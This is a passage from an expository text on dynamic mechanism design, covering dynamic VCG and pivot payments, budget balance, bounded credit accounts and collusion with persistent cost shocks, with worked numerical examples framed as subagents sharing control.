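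*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012; first presented in 2006) describes a related mechanism that lacks this last property. It pays each agent what the others actually earn and subtracts a charge based on what the centre expected the others to earn at the start. In the paper's example, one agent earns a steady 0.4 per period, while another has an even chance of earning 1 or 0 in every later period. The steady agent's charge is 0.5. If the other agent turns out to earn nothing, the steady agent is left with 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 in every later period and would rather leave. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, the steady agent would pay nothing and keep its 0.4, because neither agent reduces what the other can earn.

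### What "periodic ex post" means

Bergemann and Välimäki call their mechanism periodic ex post incentive compatible. This means that if the other subagents report truthfully, subagent i does best to report truthfully too, whatever the others' current types are and whatever has happened before. Subagent i would have no reason to lie even if it saw the others' current reports before making its own.

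The guarantee is called "periodic" because it holds only relative to what the subagents know in the current period. A subagent that wins a turn today may learn tomorrow that its task was worthless, in which case a different report would have left it better off.

The guarantee is also weaker than in a one-time VCG mechanism, where truthfulness is best even if the others lie. Bergemann and Välimäki's survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2017) notes that this stronger property generally fails in dynamic settings. Subagent i's payoff matches the group's only if the centre bases its later decisions on accurate reports. If i expected another subagent to lie next month, it might gain by steering today's decision so that the lie did less harm.

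### Why these payments and no others

A centre could postpone a payment and add interest without changing anyone's incentives, so many payment schedules would work equally well in theory. *Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) shows that if the range of possible types is wide enough, every efficient mechanism that is periodic ex post incentive compatible must charge agent i, over the whole relationship, an amount that doesn't depend on i's type, minus the other agents' total value. The size of the type-independent amount and the timing of i's payments can still vary.

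Bergemann and Välimäki settle both with the participation constraint and a condition they call efficient exit. Under efficient exit, a subagent that can no longer affect any present or future decision neither pays nor receives anything. They give two practical reasons for it. Late payments are a problem if the parties can't commit to making them, and keeping accounts open for subagents that no longer matter may be costly.

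The uniqueness theorem also assumes "diverse preferences". This means that each subagent's possible types include one that never values anything and, for every decision and every amount, one that values only that decision today, at that amount, and nothing afterwards. Under these assumptions, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies the incentive, participation and exit conditions after every history.

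The argument relies on the short-lived types. Suppose a decision costs the others 5, but the centre charges only 3 today and plans to collect the rest later. A subagent that values the decision at 4 today and nothing afterwards would misreport to get it, at a net loss to the group. The subagent would then owe nothing once it became irrelevant. If the centre instead charges 7 today and plans a refund, a short-lived subagent that values the decision at 6 should get it but would refuse to pay.

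### Bidders who are still learning

In the scheduling example, all private information exists at the start, so the centre could collect every report on the first day. Bergemann and Välimäki's second application needs reports in every period. The centre repeatedly leases one object to bidders who are unsure what it is worth to them, and only the bidder who has it in a given period learns more about its value to them. A bidder's type is their current belief about that value.

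The efficient rule gives the object to the bidder with the highest Gittins index, a number that depends only on that bidder's own beliefs. The index is the highest discounted average payoff per period that the centre can expect from giving the bidder the object and choosing when to stop. Uncertainty about a bidder's value raises the index, because the centre can continue if the bidder turns out to value the object highly and stop otherwise.

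Suppose Cara knows the object is worth 0.6 to her each period. Dev thinks it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to him, and he will learn which after using it for one period. With δ = 0.9, Cara's index is 0.6 and Dev's is about 0.91, so Dev gets the object first even though his expected value is 0.5.

The winner pays (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ and the losers pay nothing. While one bidder has the object, the others learn nothing new, so the harm to them is again a one-period delay of their whole plan. If Dev weren't there, Cara would have the object forever, which is worth 6 to her, so Dev pays 0.6. He expects to lose 0.1 in the first period, but there is an even chance that he will then gain 0.4 in every later period. His expected total gain is 1.7, which is also his marginal contribution.

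With two bidders, the price equals the loser's current expected value, but with more it can exceed every loser's expected value. If Eve joins and is sure the object is worth 0.95 to her, she wins every period. She pays 0.77 a period because Cara and Dev could together expect 7.7 without her, by trying Dev and falling back on Cara.

In other settings, losers sometimes pay. In an example from Bergemann and Välimäki's survey, the centre can give the object away only once, for a single period's use, and one bidder will learn their value next period whatever happens. With Cara's and Dev's numbers, giving the object away this period yields at most 0.6, and waiting yields 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The centre therefore waits. Neither bidder gets anything this period, but Cara pays 0.05 and Dev pays 0.06 for the delay they cause each other.

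### What the mechanism needs

The centre must solve one planning problem for the whole group, and another with each subagent left out in turn. Cavallo and colleagues point out that the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of subagents. Ten subagents with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. The problem is much easier when only one subagent can act at a time and the others' states stay the same meanwhile, as in the scheduling and leasing examples. Each subagent can then compute its own Gittins index, and the centre only has to compare the indices. Cavallo and colleagues design payments that make it best for subagents to report them correctly.

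The centre must also know the probabilities with which each type leads to later types under each decision. In *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, Leon and Etesami (2025) call this a strong assumption and try to remove it. Their seller learns the probabilities and the bidders' values from experience. The seller keeps each allocation rule for a stretch of rounds, charges nothing until the market has settled, and updates the rule and the prices between stretches. In the long run, the results come close to efficiency, truthfulness and voluntary participation. However, the proof assumes that the market can move from any state to any other in a single step, whatever the seller does. A shared facility with finite tasks doesn't satisfy this assumption, because a finished task can't become unfinished. The truthfulness result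 also assumes that the other bidders keep the same bidding strategies over time.

The mechanism makes four further assumptions:

- Types are independent across subagents. Otherwise i's report would also be evidence about the others' prospects, and i could lower its own payment by lying.
- Values are private, so that what i knows doesn't affect what a decision is worth to anyone else. The survey notes that efficient mechanisms can fail to exist without this assumption even in one-time problems, although a 2013 paper by Liu extends dynamic VCG mechanisms to some of these cases.
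- Subagents can make transfers.
- All subagents have the same discount factor.

The arguments for truthfulness and participation require no minimum level of patience. They hold for every discount factor δ between 0 and 1, even if types persist forever.

Bergemann and Välimäki also say that the centre needs to commit only to the payments and charges it has promised for the current period. A centre that wants the highest total value has no reason to abandon the best plan later, since the rest of that plan will still be best. *On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism* (Yoon, 2015), however, assumes that the centre is committed to future payments, though the subagents needn't be. This assumption matters if the centre has other aims, because a subagent reports truthfully now only if it expects the same payment rule in later periods.

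### When the payments leave a surplus or a deficit

Suppose two parts of a person value a free evening at 6 and 4, and tonight's choice doesn't affect later evenings. If neither part owns the evening, the part that values it at 6 gets it and pays 4, which leaves the centre with a surplus of 4. If the other part controls the evening by default, the first part still gets it but has to buy it, and the centre runs the usual VCG deficit, which here is 2.

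The difference depends on what the others could do without subagent i. When subagents compete for a shared resource, the others could make the same decision without i, so the plan they would choose for themselves is at least as good for them, and no payment is negative. In the three-task example, the centre collects payments worth 0.96 at the start. But if i is the seller in a trade, the buyer has nothing to buy without it. W₋ᵢ is zero for both sides, so each side's marginal contribution is the entire gain from trade.

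Yoon (2015) finds the same problem in exchanges where some participants supply the resource, and in projects that need several parties at once. If a project worth V needs all n subagents, each has a marginal contribution of V. The centre must therefore leave them nV in total, which is (n − 1)V more than the project is worth.

For a buyer and a seller who meet repeatedly, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the repeated VCG mechanism of the previous section. The remedy for its deficit is again an entry fee, which brings back the need for patience. Yoon's 2021 paper studies a case where each side's value starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays the same from one period to the next with probability α. If the two meet only twice and don't discount the future, fees cover the deficit only when α is at most 1/2, meaning that values are no more likely to stay the same than to change. If they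 meet forever, fees are enough when δ ≥ 1/(3 − 2α), which is the earlier threshold of 1/(2 − γ) with α = (1 + γ)/2.

With only two possible values, however, this threshold applies to the pivot mechanism but not to efficient trade in general. A fixed price of 1/2 would be efficient without a subsidy, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's two-value example. Yoon (2015) points out more generally that payoff equivalence fails when there are finitely many types, so another efficient mechanism may balance the budget even where the pivot mechanism with fees can't.

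The same paper proves that fees cover the deficit for any number of sufficiently patient subagents if there are finitely many types, decisions don't affect how types change, every combination of types can eventually be reached from every other, and the process doesn't follow a fixed cycle. With enough patience, the budget then balances in expectation from the start and from every later period onwards.

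Bergemann and Välimäki assume diverse preferences for their uniqueness theorem, and this assumption violates the last condition. If the buyer and the seller might both start as a type that will never value anything, the deficit remains no matter how patient they are, as it does with any worst type that never changes. Yoon notes that the budget can still balance if nobody starts as such a type and the chance of becoming one later is small.

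Even when the fees are large enough, they don't make payments balance exactly in each period. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes an efficient mechanism by Athey and Segal that does balance payments exactly in each period but doesn't always keep every subagent willing to stay.

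## Balancing payments while every subagent stays willing

Entry fees let Ann's aunt break even on average, but she may at times be hundreds of pounds out of pocket. A group of subagents may have no outsider to cover such shortfalls, in which case any payment to one subagent must come from the others in the same period. This makes honesty harder to sustain, because a subagent that funds another's reward has a reason to distort anything the reward depends on. Athey and Segal (2007), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, found payments that remove this incentive. Athey and Miller, and also Lamba, studied what else is needed to keep every subagent willing to stay.

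### Paying each subagent what the others gain

Athey and Segal (2013) start with what they call the team mechanism. In every period the centre makes the efficient decision and pays each subagent the total value the others get from it. Each subagent then receives the whole group's value, counting its own, so it does best by reporting truthfully. The centre needs very little information about the subagents' preferences, because it can ask each one afterwards how much the decision was worth and pay each of the others that amount.

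The drawback of the team mechanism is that the centre pays out (n − 1)V, where n is the number of subagents and V is the total value. For Ann and Ben, it is the same VCG mechanism they already ran every Saturday, with an average deficit of £10.

For a one-time decision, the mechanism of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (AGV) removes this deficit. Each party receives a payment equal to the expected effect of its report on the others. The others can't change that payment through their own reports, so they can fund it without being tempted to lie. In the car example, Ben's payment to Ann is £15 + (v² − c²)/120. But the expectations have to match what the parties believe when they report, and those beliefs change over several periods.

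### Why a simple dynamic copy fails

Athey and Segal illustrate the problem with an example in which a seller supplies a buyer in two periods. The seller privately knows its capacity k, between 0 and 1, and making x units costs it x²/(2k) in either period. A unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first period and b in the second. The buyer learns b, which lies between 0 and 2, only after the first period. The efficient quantities are k and then kb, so the first trade reveals the seller's capacity to the buyer.

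Under AGV, the buyer pays the amount that a seller of average capacity would lose given the buyer's report of b. Suppose the average capacity is 0.5, the actual capacity is 0.75 and the true b is 0.8, so the efficient second-period quantity is 0.6. This seller delivers more units per unit of reported value than an average one would, and the buyer doesn't pay for the difference. The buyer therefore does best by reporting 1.2. They then trade 0.9 units, which is too many, and lose a quarter of the second period's gain.

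The centre could instead charge the buyer the cost implied by the seller's report of k. The buyer then reports truthfully, but the money has to go to the seller, who can raise the charge by claiming a larger capacity. Together, this charge and the seller's AGV payment give the seller a reason to report 1.5 times its true capacity, where the range allows.

### The balanced team mechanism

Athey and Segal's solution is to pay for changes in expectations. Whenever subagent i reports, the centre compares two forecasts of what the others will get from now on:

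eᵢ = (others' expected value after i's new report) − (others' expected value just before it).

Both forecasts use the others' reports from the previous period. The centre pays eᵢ to subagent i and splits the cost equally among the others, so that i's transfer in each period is

eᵢ − (the sum of eⱼ over all other subagents j) / (n − 1).

A negative eᵢ means that i pays and the others receive. Across the group the transfers add up to exactly zero.

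In the supply example, the buyer now pays k(b² − E[b²])/2, where E[b²] is the average of b². If b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, this average is 4/3. With k = 0.75, a buyer who reports 1.5 pays 0.34, while one who reports 0.8 receives 0.26. The buyer faces the true cost of each extra unit, so it reports truthfully. The seller gains nothing from exaggerating k, because what it receives from some buyers and what it pays to others both scale up and still cancel on average.

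The general argument has two parts. The first concerns the payments that i helps to fund. If subagent j reports truthfully, the centre's forecast is correct given what it knows, so the expected change in the forecast is zero and eⱼ averages zero. Because types are independent, i's lies don't make the centre's predictions about j's next report less accurate. Whatever i reports, its average contribution to j's payments is therefore zero.

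The second part concerns i's own payments. Each payment starts from the centre's forecast of what the others will get, as it stood after the previous payment, apart from changes caused by the others' reports, which average zero. Over the whole relationship, the payments therefore add up, on average, to what the others actually get minus what the centre forecast at the start. Subagent i can't affect that initial forecast, so its incentives are the same as under the team mechanism.

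### When the scheme enforces itself

This argument doesn't guarantee that every subagent will stay. If Ann's and Ben's types are drawn afresh every Saturday and they add the fixed £15, the balanced team mechanism is equivalent to making the AGV payment every week. Ben expects to lose £5 on his worst Saturday, as he did when paying by instalments, so before he sees Ann's report he is again willing to take part whenever δ is at least 1/2.

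The temptation to leave can be stronger after the reports come in. Suppose both types are just below £60 and Ben's is slightly higher. Ann should then lend the car for about £15, although lending it costs her nearly £60. That leaves her about £45 worse off than if she kept it. If nobody can force her to lend it, she will do so only if the rest of the relationship is worth at least that much to her, which requires a δ of at least 0.9.

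Athey and Segal study this case, in which no outside party enforces anything and cooperation ends for good if someone visibly fails to make a payment or carry out a decision. Patience alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the payments reflect effects on all later periods and may grow as the subagents become more patient. Patient subagents will keep to the scheme without outside enforcement if their present types have only a limited influence on the distant future.

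In the simple model of persistence, suppose a report changes the others' value by £10 a period for as long as the type lasts. Their expected discounted total then changes by 10/(1 − δγ). If γ is 0.9, this never exceeds £100, while the value of the relationship grows without limit as δ approaches 1. If γ is 1, the payments grow as fast as the value of the relationship, so more patience doesn't help.

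### What happens when subagents know too much

*A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) identifies a weakness in the balanced team mechanism when there are three or more subagents. The mechanism relies on no subagent knowing more about another than the other's latest report reveals.

In Csóka's example, a group will eventually decide whether to do a project that costs Green 6. Blue and Red each get 4 from it if their final type is high and 1 if it is low, so the project is worthwhile only if both are high. In each round before the decision, Blue and Red report their current probability of ending up high. When Blue's probability rises, the project becomes more likely, and it would give Red 4 but cost Green 6, a combined loss of 2. Blue therefore pays 2 × (Red's last report) × (the rise in Blue's own report), and it receives money at the same rate when its report falls.

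In effect, Blue buys and sells its own reported probability at a price set by Red's last report. If Red last reported 0, Blue can raise its report to 1 for free. If Red also moves to 1, Blue can drop back to 0 in the next round and collect 2. Red can do the same at prices set by Blue's reports. If they alternate between 0 and 1 together, each collects 2 every second round without paying for its own rises, largely at the expense of the rest of the group. They don't need to agree on this beforehand, because whenever one reports 0, the other can join in for free.

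Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium if each subagent believes the other's last report is the best available forecast. But Csóka argues that if there is even a small chance that one of them has a slightly different forecast, every equilibrium involves this kind of alternation.

The proposed repair processes the reports one at a time, compares each with the most recent reports from the others, and averages over the possible orders. Blue and Red then buy and sell at the same price, so alternating earns nothing. The centre also drops the equal split, and each subagent pays exactly what it gains from another's report. Truthful reporting then guarantees every subagent its expected payoff whatever the others do, which also protects it against collusion. With two subagents who never receive news in the same round, the two mechanisms are the same. The repaired mechanism still requires everyone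 to know the initial types, and each subagent must be the first to report a change in its own type.

### Exact balance when types leak

With two subagents, leaks cause problems within a single period. Suppose Ben's value is £40 and he has seen that Ann's trouble is only £10. Under the AGV rule, he pays £27.50 if he reports honestly, but he can get the car for about £15 by reporting £11.

Athey and Miller, who assume that types are drawn afresh each period, therefore require honesty to be best even for a party that knows the other's current type. Under this requirement, if payments must balance exactly in every period, the parties cannot achieve efficiency, however patient they are.

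Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben are deciding whether to trade. If Ben might know Ann's type, his payment can depend on his own report only through the decision's effect on Ann, so it must be the VCG payment plus an amount that depends only on her report. Likewise, Ann's payment must be the VCG payment plus an amount that depends only on his report. These two amounts must cancel the VCG deficit, which is v − c when they trade and zero otherwise.

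Suppose each type is either £20 or £40, which gives four cases. The deficit is £20 when Ben's type is £40 and Ann's is £20, and zero in the other three cases. If the deficit were the sum of one amount that depends only on Ben's type and another that depends only on Ann's, the two cases with equal types would have the same combined deficit as the two with unequal types. The combined deficits are £0 and £20, so no such amounts exist. Promising future rewards doesn't help either, because if all later trade is efficient, the total future value is fixed and any reward for Ben comes out of Ann's share.

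The loss doesn't shrink towards zero as the parties become more patient. In Athey and Miller's calculations, the parties often do best by using one posted price forever. For uniform types, this captures 75% of the first-best gain at every δ. Where a more complicated scheme did better, the improvement was very small. The result depends on the strict requirement of honesty. If current types stay hidden, general folk theorems imply that patient parties can reach efficiency with exact balance.

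*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) shows that uncertainty about which payment rule will apply can restore exact balance in a one-time mechanism, but only if the original payments leave no deficit.

### A credit account with limits

Ann and Ben could let a bank absorb the weekly imbalances. Under the instalment mechanism, they pay in £10 between them every Saturday, and the bank pays out the gain from trade. On the half of Saturdays when they don't trade, the balance rises by £10. On a Saturday with the largest possible gain, it falls by £50. These changes average zero, but the balance follows a random walk, so its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of weeks, from about £140 after 100 Saturdays to £1,400 after 10,000. Athey and Miller point out that the balance eventually passes any limit, so either the bank or the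 traders run out of money.

Their alternative is an account with a floor and a ceiling. It neither pays nor charges interest, and the traders back what they borrow with collateral. A balance of zero means they have borrowed as much as they can. The rules change with the balance. For δ = 0.95 and the uniform example in pounds, they are roughly as follows.

| Balance | What Ann and Ben do | Share of weeks |
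|---|---|---|
| £0 to £46 | Trade only when the gain is large, and never take money out | 2.2% |
| £46 to £266 | Trade efficiently and pay in about £3 a week on average | 48.7% |
| £266 to £445 | Trade efficiently and take out about £3 a week on average | 48.8% |
| £445 to £451 | Don't trade, and take out a fixed sum | 0.3% |

Near the floor, they trade only if Ann's trouble is below £30 and Ben's value exceeds £30 by a margin that grows with her trouble. Ben then pays at least £30, Ann receives at most £30, and the difference goes into the account.

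The traders expect withdrawals when the balance is above the £266 line and deposits when it is below, so a trader whose honest report would push the balance below the line would have a reason to lie. The mechanism removes this reason by adding an extra withdrawal, worth about £130 at this δ, whenever the balance falls below the line. It adds a matching deposit whenever the balance rises above it. More patient traders need larger compensation because the change in prospects matters more to them. This is why the line is in the middle of the range, far from both limits. If it were close to the floor, the account would run out of money when its largest payment to the traders was due.

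The next table converts Athey and Miller's results for uniform types into the car example. The last column gives the pair's expected discounted gain from trade over the whole relationship.

| Arrangement | δ | Share of first-best gain | Collateral needed | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | any | 75% | none | £7.50/(1 − δ) |
| Bounded account, nearly efficient | 0.67 | 90.1% | £102 | £27 |
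| | 0.90 | 96.7% | £169 | £97 |
| | 0.95 | 98.9% | £258 | £198 |
| | 0.99 | 99.998% | £953 | £1,000 |
| Bounded account, exactly efficient | 0.95 | 100% | £1,126 | £200 |
| | 0.99 | 100% | £6,320 | £1,000 |

So modestly patient traders can get 90.1% of the gain, but only if they can post collateral worth nearly four times what they expect to gain from trading with each other. Athey and Miller find this requirement less demanding because they compare the collateral with a larger figure, which also includes what the seller gets from keeping the object.

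The exactly efficient version uses only two sets of rules. Below a certain balance the traders never withdraw, and above it they never deposit. They trade efficiently under both sets. When types are uniformly distributed, this version requires a δ of at least 0.93. Athey and Miller suspect that for some distributions of types, particularly those where the largest possible gain is far above the average one, no account with limits can be exactly efficient at any δ. The nearly efficient version covers these cases if the traders are patient enough.

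The bank makes no profit on average if a random draw sets the opening balance. The model also assumes that Ann and Ben don't coordinate their reports. If they did, they could take the largest possible withdrawal every week and keep the account at its floor.

The absence of interest also matters. Athey and Miller expect that with positive interest, their mechanisms would generally need more patience and a wider range of balances. Interest instead helps the platform that Ma and colleagues study. If the rate is high enough, the profits the platform saves early pay for larger subsidies later, which brings its results closer to those of the best fixed price.

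### A small fee every period

Lamba allows types to persist and lets each party leave at the start of any period, after learning its own type. An intermediary may lend money but can also leave, so the budget must balance in the interim sense. If each party's reports become public at the end of every period, interim balance is no easier to achieve than exact balance, so any decision rule that works with such an intermediary also works with direct payments between the two parties.

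The proof removes the intermediary in two steps. Suppose that after some history the intermediary expects to make £4 from then on. The mechanism can allocate £2 of this to Ann and £2 to Ben. These amounts don't depend on what either reports next, so they don't affect those reports. They may depend on what Ann and Ben reported last period, but the mechanism adjusts that period's payments to offset their expected value. The intermediary then expects to make exactly zero from every point onwards, so each period's payments balance on average.

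The second step makes them balance exactly, in the same way as AGV. Ben pays Ann

(what Ann would expect to receive given her report) + (what Ben would expect to pay given his report) − (Ben's average payment).

Each party faces the same expected payment for each report as before, so both remain honest and willing to stay.

Lamba also shows exactly when efficient trade is possible. At the start of each period, the intermediary charges both parties a fee and then runs a one-time VCG mechanism. Each fee leaves the worst type just willing to stay, and after the first period it depends only on the other party's previous type. Efficient trade is possible if and only if the intermediary expects to break even with these fees, both at the start and after every possible pair of types.

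In Lamba's example, the buyer's value is 1 or 0.05, the seller's cost is 0.95 or 0, and δ is 0.95. Each party is equally likely to start with either of its two types. Unlike in the two-value examples above, no fixed price is efficient, because trade between value 1 and cost 0.95 needs a price of at least 0.95, and trade between value 0.05 and cost 0 needs a price of at most 0.05.

When types are drawn afresh, VCG runs an average deficit of 0.2 a period here, and the two fees bring in 0.45. The table shows how the buyer's fee changes with α, the probability that a type stays the same, which equals (1 + γ)/2. The seller's fees mirror the buyer's. The last column compares the largest fee with the one-off bond the buyer would have to post if the intermediary collected everything at the start.

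| α | γ | First fee | Fee after a seller cost of 0 | Fee after a seller cost of 0.95 | Upfront bond, relative to the largest fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 20.0 times |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.230 | 0.215 | 19.3 times |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.192 | 17.9 times |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.209 | 0.259 | 0.160 | 16.2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.188 | 0.261 | 0.114 | 14.4 times |

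Persistence makes the fees depend more on recent events. If the seller's cost was 0 last period, it is likely to be 0 again, so even a buyer with a low value has good prospects and will pay more to stay.

The intermediary's position is weakest after the best pair of types for trade, value 1 and cost 0. VCG pays out most when the gain from trade is largest, and with persistent types another large gain is likely to follow. At α = 0.9, the intermediary then expects to lose about 0.2 in the next period. It would leave if it looked only one period ahead, but it still expects a net gain over time.

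Without an intermediary, the parties have to act as each other's bank, and their payments can become much larger than the fees. Lamba calculates these payments for an equal split of the surplus. With fresh types, the buyer pays 0.625 when its value is 1 and the seller's cost is 0. At α = 0.9, if the seller's cost has just fallen from 0.95, the buyer pays 1.61 for the same trade, which is more than the good is worth to it. When the buyer's value is low and the seller's cost is high for the second period in a row, the seller pays the buyer 0.29 even though they don't trade.

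### Which limit comes first

Lamba's test is easier to pass when subagents are more patient and harder when their types are more persistent. If any type can change into any other, then for every fixed level of persistence, efficiency is possible once patience is high enough. But if a one-time bargain would fail, then for every fixed level of patience δ below 1, efficiency fails once persistence is high enough.

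The earlier threshold δ ≥ 1/(2 − γ), still necessary in the symmetric example, illustrates both statements. Subagents with δ = 0.99 fail it once γ exceeds about 0.99, and those with δ = 0.999 fail it once γ exceeds about 0.999, so whether subagents meet the threshold depends roughly on which of δ and γ is closer to 1.

### Commitment, credit and information

The arrangements differ in what they ask of the subagents and of anyone who helps them.

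| Arrangement | Commitment | Credit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced team mechanism | Subagents stay and pay as agreed, unless they are patient enough for the scheme to enforce itself | None from outside | Each knows only its own type and the public reports |
| Bounded account | Subagents can leave at any time, but must not cheat the bank together | Limited, and backed by collateral | Current types may leak, but must be drawn afresh each period |
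| Fee and VCG every period | Subagents and the intermediary can each leave when they expect to lose by staying | The intermediary covers temporary deficits | Current types may leak, and types may persist |
| Direct payments between the parties | Subagents can leave at the start of a period | The parties carry each other's debts | Current types stay hidden until both have reported, and past reports are public |

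Lamba's equivalence between the last two rows holds only under the information conditions in the last row, so it doesn't show that an intermediary is unnecessary in general. If a party can learn the other's current type before reporting, the fee mechanism still works under the same test, but Athey and Miller's impossibility result applies to direct payments.

Hiding past reports also breaks the equivalence. Suppose each party sees only its own payments and whether a trade took place. Direct payments must not reveal anything more, so after any series of past trades there can be only one price for trading and one payment for not trading. In the example with values 1 and 0.05, no single price supports all the worthwhile trades, and the parties lose efficiency however patient they are.

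Subagents that settle directly with each other need payments that vary with both reports, so they do better when past reports are open to everyone and only the current ones stay secret until both are in. This goes against a common rule in mechanism design, which Lamba traces to Myerson, that participants should learn as little as possible because each extra piece of information creates new opportunities to lie. The rule doesn't account for participants seeing what they pay.

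## Trading favours without money: collusion with persistent types

The mechanisms so far all rely on transfers. Subagents may have no currency that they all value equally, but a subagent can still give way today in return for getting its way later. Such favours are harder to value than money, because their worth depends on the types of the subagents who give and receive them.

Economists have studied this kind of exchange in cartels. Firms that fix prices have reason to avoid paying each other, since payments leave evidence, but one firm can instead let another serve more of the market. Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell worked out how far such favours can replace payments, first when firms' costs change at random every period and then when they persist.

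### A cartel as a model of shared control

*Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) models firms that sell the same product and meet in every period without end. Each period has four steps:

1. Each firm privately learns its cost of supplying the market. This cost is independent of the other firms' costs but may depend on the firm's own cost last period.
2. The firms announce their costs. The announcements are cheap talk: they cost nothing, bind nobody, and nobody can check them.
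3. Each firm publicly sets a price and the largest share of the market that it will serve.
4. Customers buy from the firm with the lowest price. They always buy the same total quantity, provided the price is no higher than their reservation price r, which is above every possible cost. Firms that tie for the lowest price split the market within the limits they have set.

A firm with cost c that serves a share s of the market at price r earns (r − c)s.

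We can apply this to a mind by treating each firm as a subagent and its market share as its share of control over the joint action. The margin r − c is what full control is worth to that subagent in that period. Every subagent always wants control, but the group does best when control goes to the one with the lowest cost, since it gains the most. Undercutting the agreed price corresponds to seizing control out of turn.

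"Efficient" here means efficient for the colluders. At the first-best, the firms charge r and the firm with the lowest cost does all the work. Customers pay r whether or not the firms divide the work well, so they gain nothing from better collusion. A group of subagents could likewise cooperate perfectly at the expense of anyone outside the group.

The firms are tempted to lie about their costs and to undercut the agreed price. The threat of a price war can deter undercutting because everyone can see it, but nobody can detect a lie about costs, so the scheme itself must make lying unprofitable.

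Athey and Bagwell's worked numbers are in their 2004 draft of the same title. The draft's main text includes a general method for checking equilibria and an analysis of efficient production with permanent costs. In the published version, this material is in a separate supplement.

### Repaying favours when costs change every period

Suppose two firms each have a cost of 1 or 2 with equal chance, drawn again each period, and the reservation price is 3. (These numbers are an illustration, not Athey and Bagwell's.) If the firms always split the market equally, the average cost of serving it is 1.5. If the lower-cost firm serves everyone, the average falls to 1.25.

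But a firm with a cost of 2 loses business by admitting it. Claiming a low cost instead raises its share from nothing to half if the other firm reports a low cost, and from half to the whole market if the other reports a high cost. Either way, the lie gains it half the market, worth 0.5 at its margin of 1.

*Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (2001), also by Athey and Bagwell, shows how firms can reward honesty with future market share. A firm that admits to a high cost gets a larger share later, when the firms have the same cost, because their total profit then doesn't depend on which of them serves the market. If there are finitely many possible costs, such ties keep occurring, and the firms can earn the first-best profit once δ is above some threshold below 1.

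In the example, the two costs match half the time. A firm that gets the whole market instead of half in the next period's ties expects to gain 0.375, or 0.34 after discounting at δ = 0.9. This is less than the 0.5 it could gain by lying, so one period of favourable ties isn't enough, and the firms have to carry the debt into later periods.

Colluding firms must also be able to tell who owes whom. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) studies firms whose costs change every period and whose punishments must fall on everyone equally, as in a market where firms see the winning price but can't tell which rival set it. These firms can discourage lying about costs only with price wars that hurt them all. Under a common condition on the distribution of costs, their best arrangement is to charge one fixed price whatever their costs.

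A fixed rota needs no reports. Aoyagi (2007) points out that bidders in repeated auctions may do better by taking turns to win than by competing each time. However, a rota isn't fully efficient, because the bidder who wants the object most may lose when it isn't their turn.

### Equal shares and the threat of a price war

When costs persist, a firm's report also affects what the other firms will believe about it next period. The firms can avoid this by ignoring their costs, which economists call pooling. In the best pooling scheme, every firm charges r and takes an equal share forever. Nobody learns anything about anyone's costs, so nobody has a reason to manipulate what others believe. The firms get the high price but save nothing on production.

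Each firm could still undercut r slightly and take the whole market. In Athey and Bagwell's model, the threat of a price war that has some chance of ending each period deters this. Suppose costs of 1 and 2 are now permanent, with a price of 3 and δ = 0.9. In one such war, the price falls to 1, and after each period in which both firms comply, it returns to 3 with probability 1/9. A firm with a cost of 2 loses money during the war and expects zero profit overall. No voluntary punishment can be harsher for this firm, because it could always stop selling and earn zero.

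A firm with a cost of 1 breaks even during the war and expects a profit of 5 overall, while equal sharing at the high price would give it 10. Undercutting would earn it 1 more today but lose it 4.5 in discounted future profit, so it keeps to the agreement.

With permanent costs, a lowest possible cost L, a highest possible cost H and I firms, this threat is strong enough when

δ ≥ (r − L)(I − 1) / ((r − L)I − (H − L)).

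In the example, the threshold is 2/3. It falls to about 0.64 if each firm's cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9, and to about 0.61 if both costs change at random every period. Persistence makes collusion harder to sustain because a low-cost firm expects to keep its advantage during a price war, so it has less to fear from one.

When costs are permanent, firms can use an even harsher threat. After a firm undercuts, the others could believe forever that it has the lowest possible cost and set their own prices barely above that cost. The cheat then earns almost nothing, and the threshold for two firms falls to 1/2. But the others must keep believing this however often the cheat's later prices contradict it, and according to the draft, the threat isn't robust if costs can change.

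### The odd–even rotation

Equal sharing ignores the firms' costs. Athey and Bagwell improve on it with a two-period rotation. In odd periods, the firms report their costs, and a firm that alone reports a low cost gets more than half of the market. In the even period that follows, nobody reports, and that firm gets less than half. The price is r throughout, and firms that report the same cost split the market equally in both periods.

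In another example, costs are 1 or 2, the price is 3 and δ = 0.9. Suppose the firm that reports the lower cost serves 0.9 of the market instead of 0.5, and the other serves 0.1. In the next period, the firm that reported the lower cost gives back a share x and serves 0.5 − x. Whatever the other firm reports, a firm that claims a low cost instead of a high one serves 0.4 more of the market now and x less in the next period.

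A firm with a high cost has a margin of 1 today, so it reports honestly if

0.9 × x × (3 − its expected cost next period) ≥ 0.4 × 1.

A firm with a low cost has a margin of 2, so it reports honestly if

0.9 × x × (3 − its expected cost next period) ≤ 0.4 × 2.

With fresh draws, both types expect a cost of 1.5 next period. The give-back must be at least 0.30. Firms would still be honest with a give-back of up to 0.59, but a firm can't give back more than the half it would otherwise serve. If costs stay the same with probability 0.9 (γ = 0.8 in the earlier notation, since a fresh draw can repeat the old cost), the high-cost firm expects a cost of 1.9 next period and the low-cost firm expects 1.1. With permanent costs, only one give-back meets both conditions.

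| Costs | Give-back that keeps both types honest | Saving in the odd period | Discounted extra cost in the even period | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
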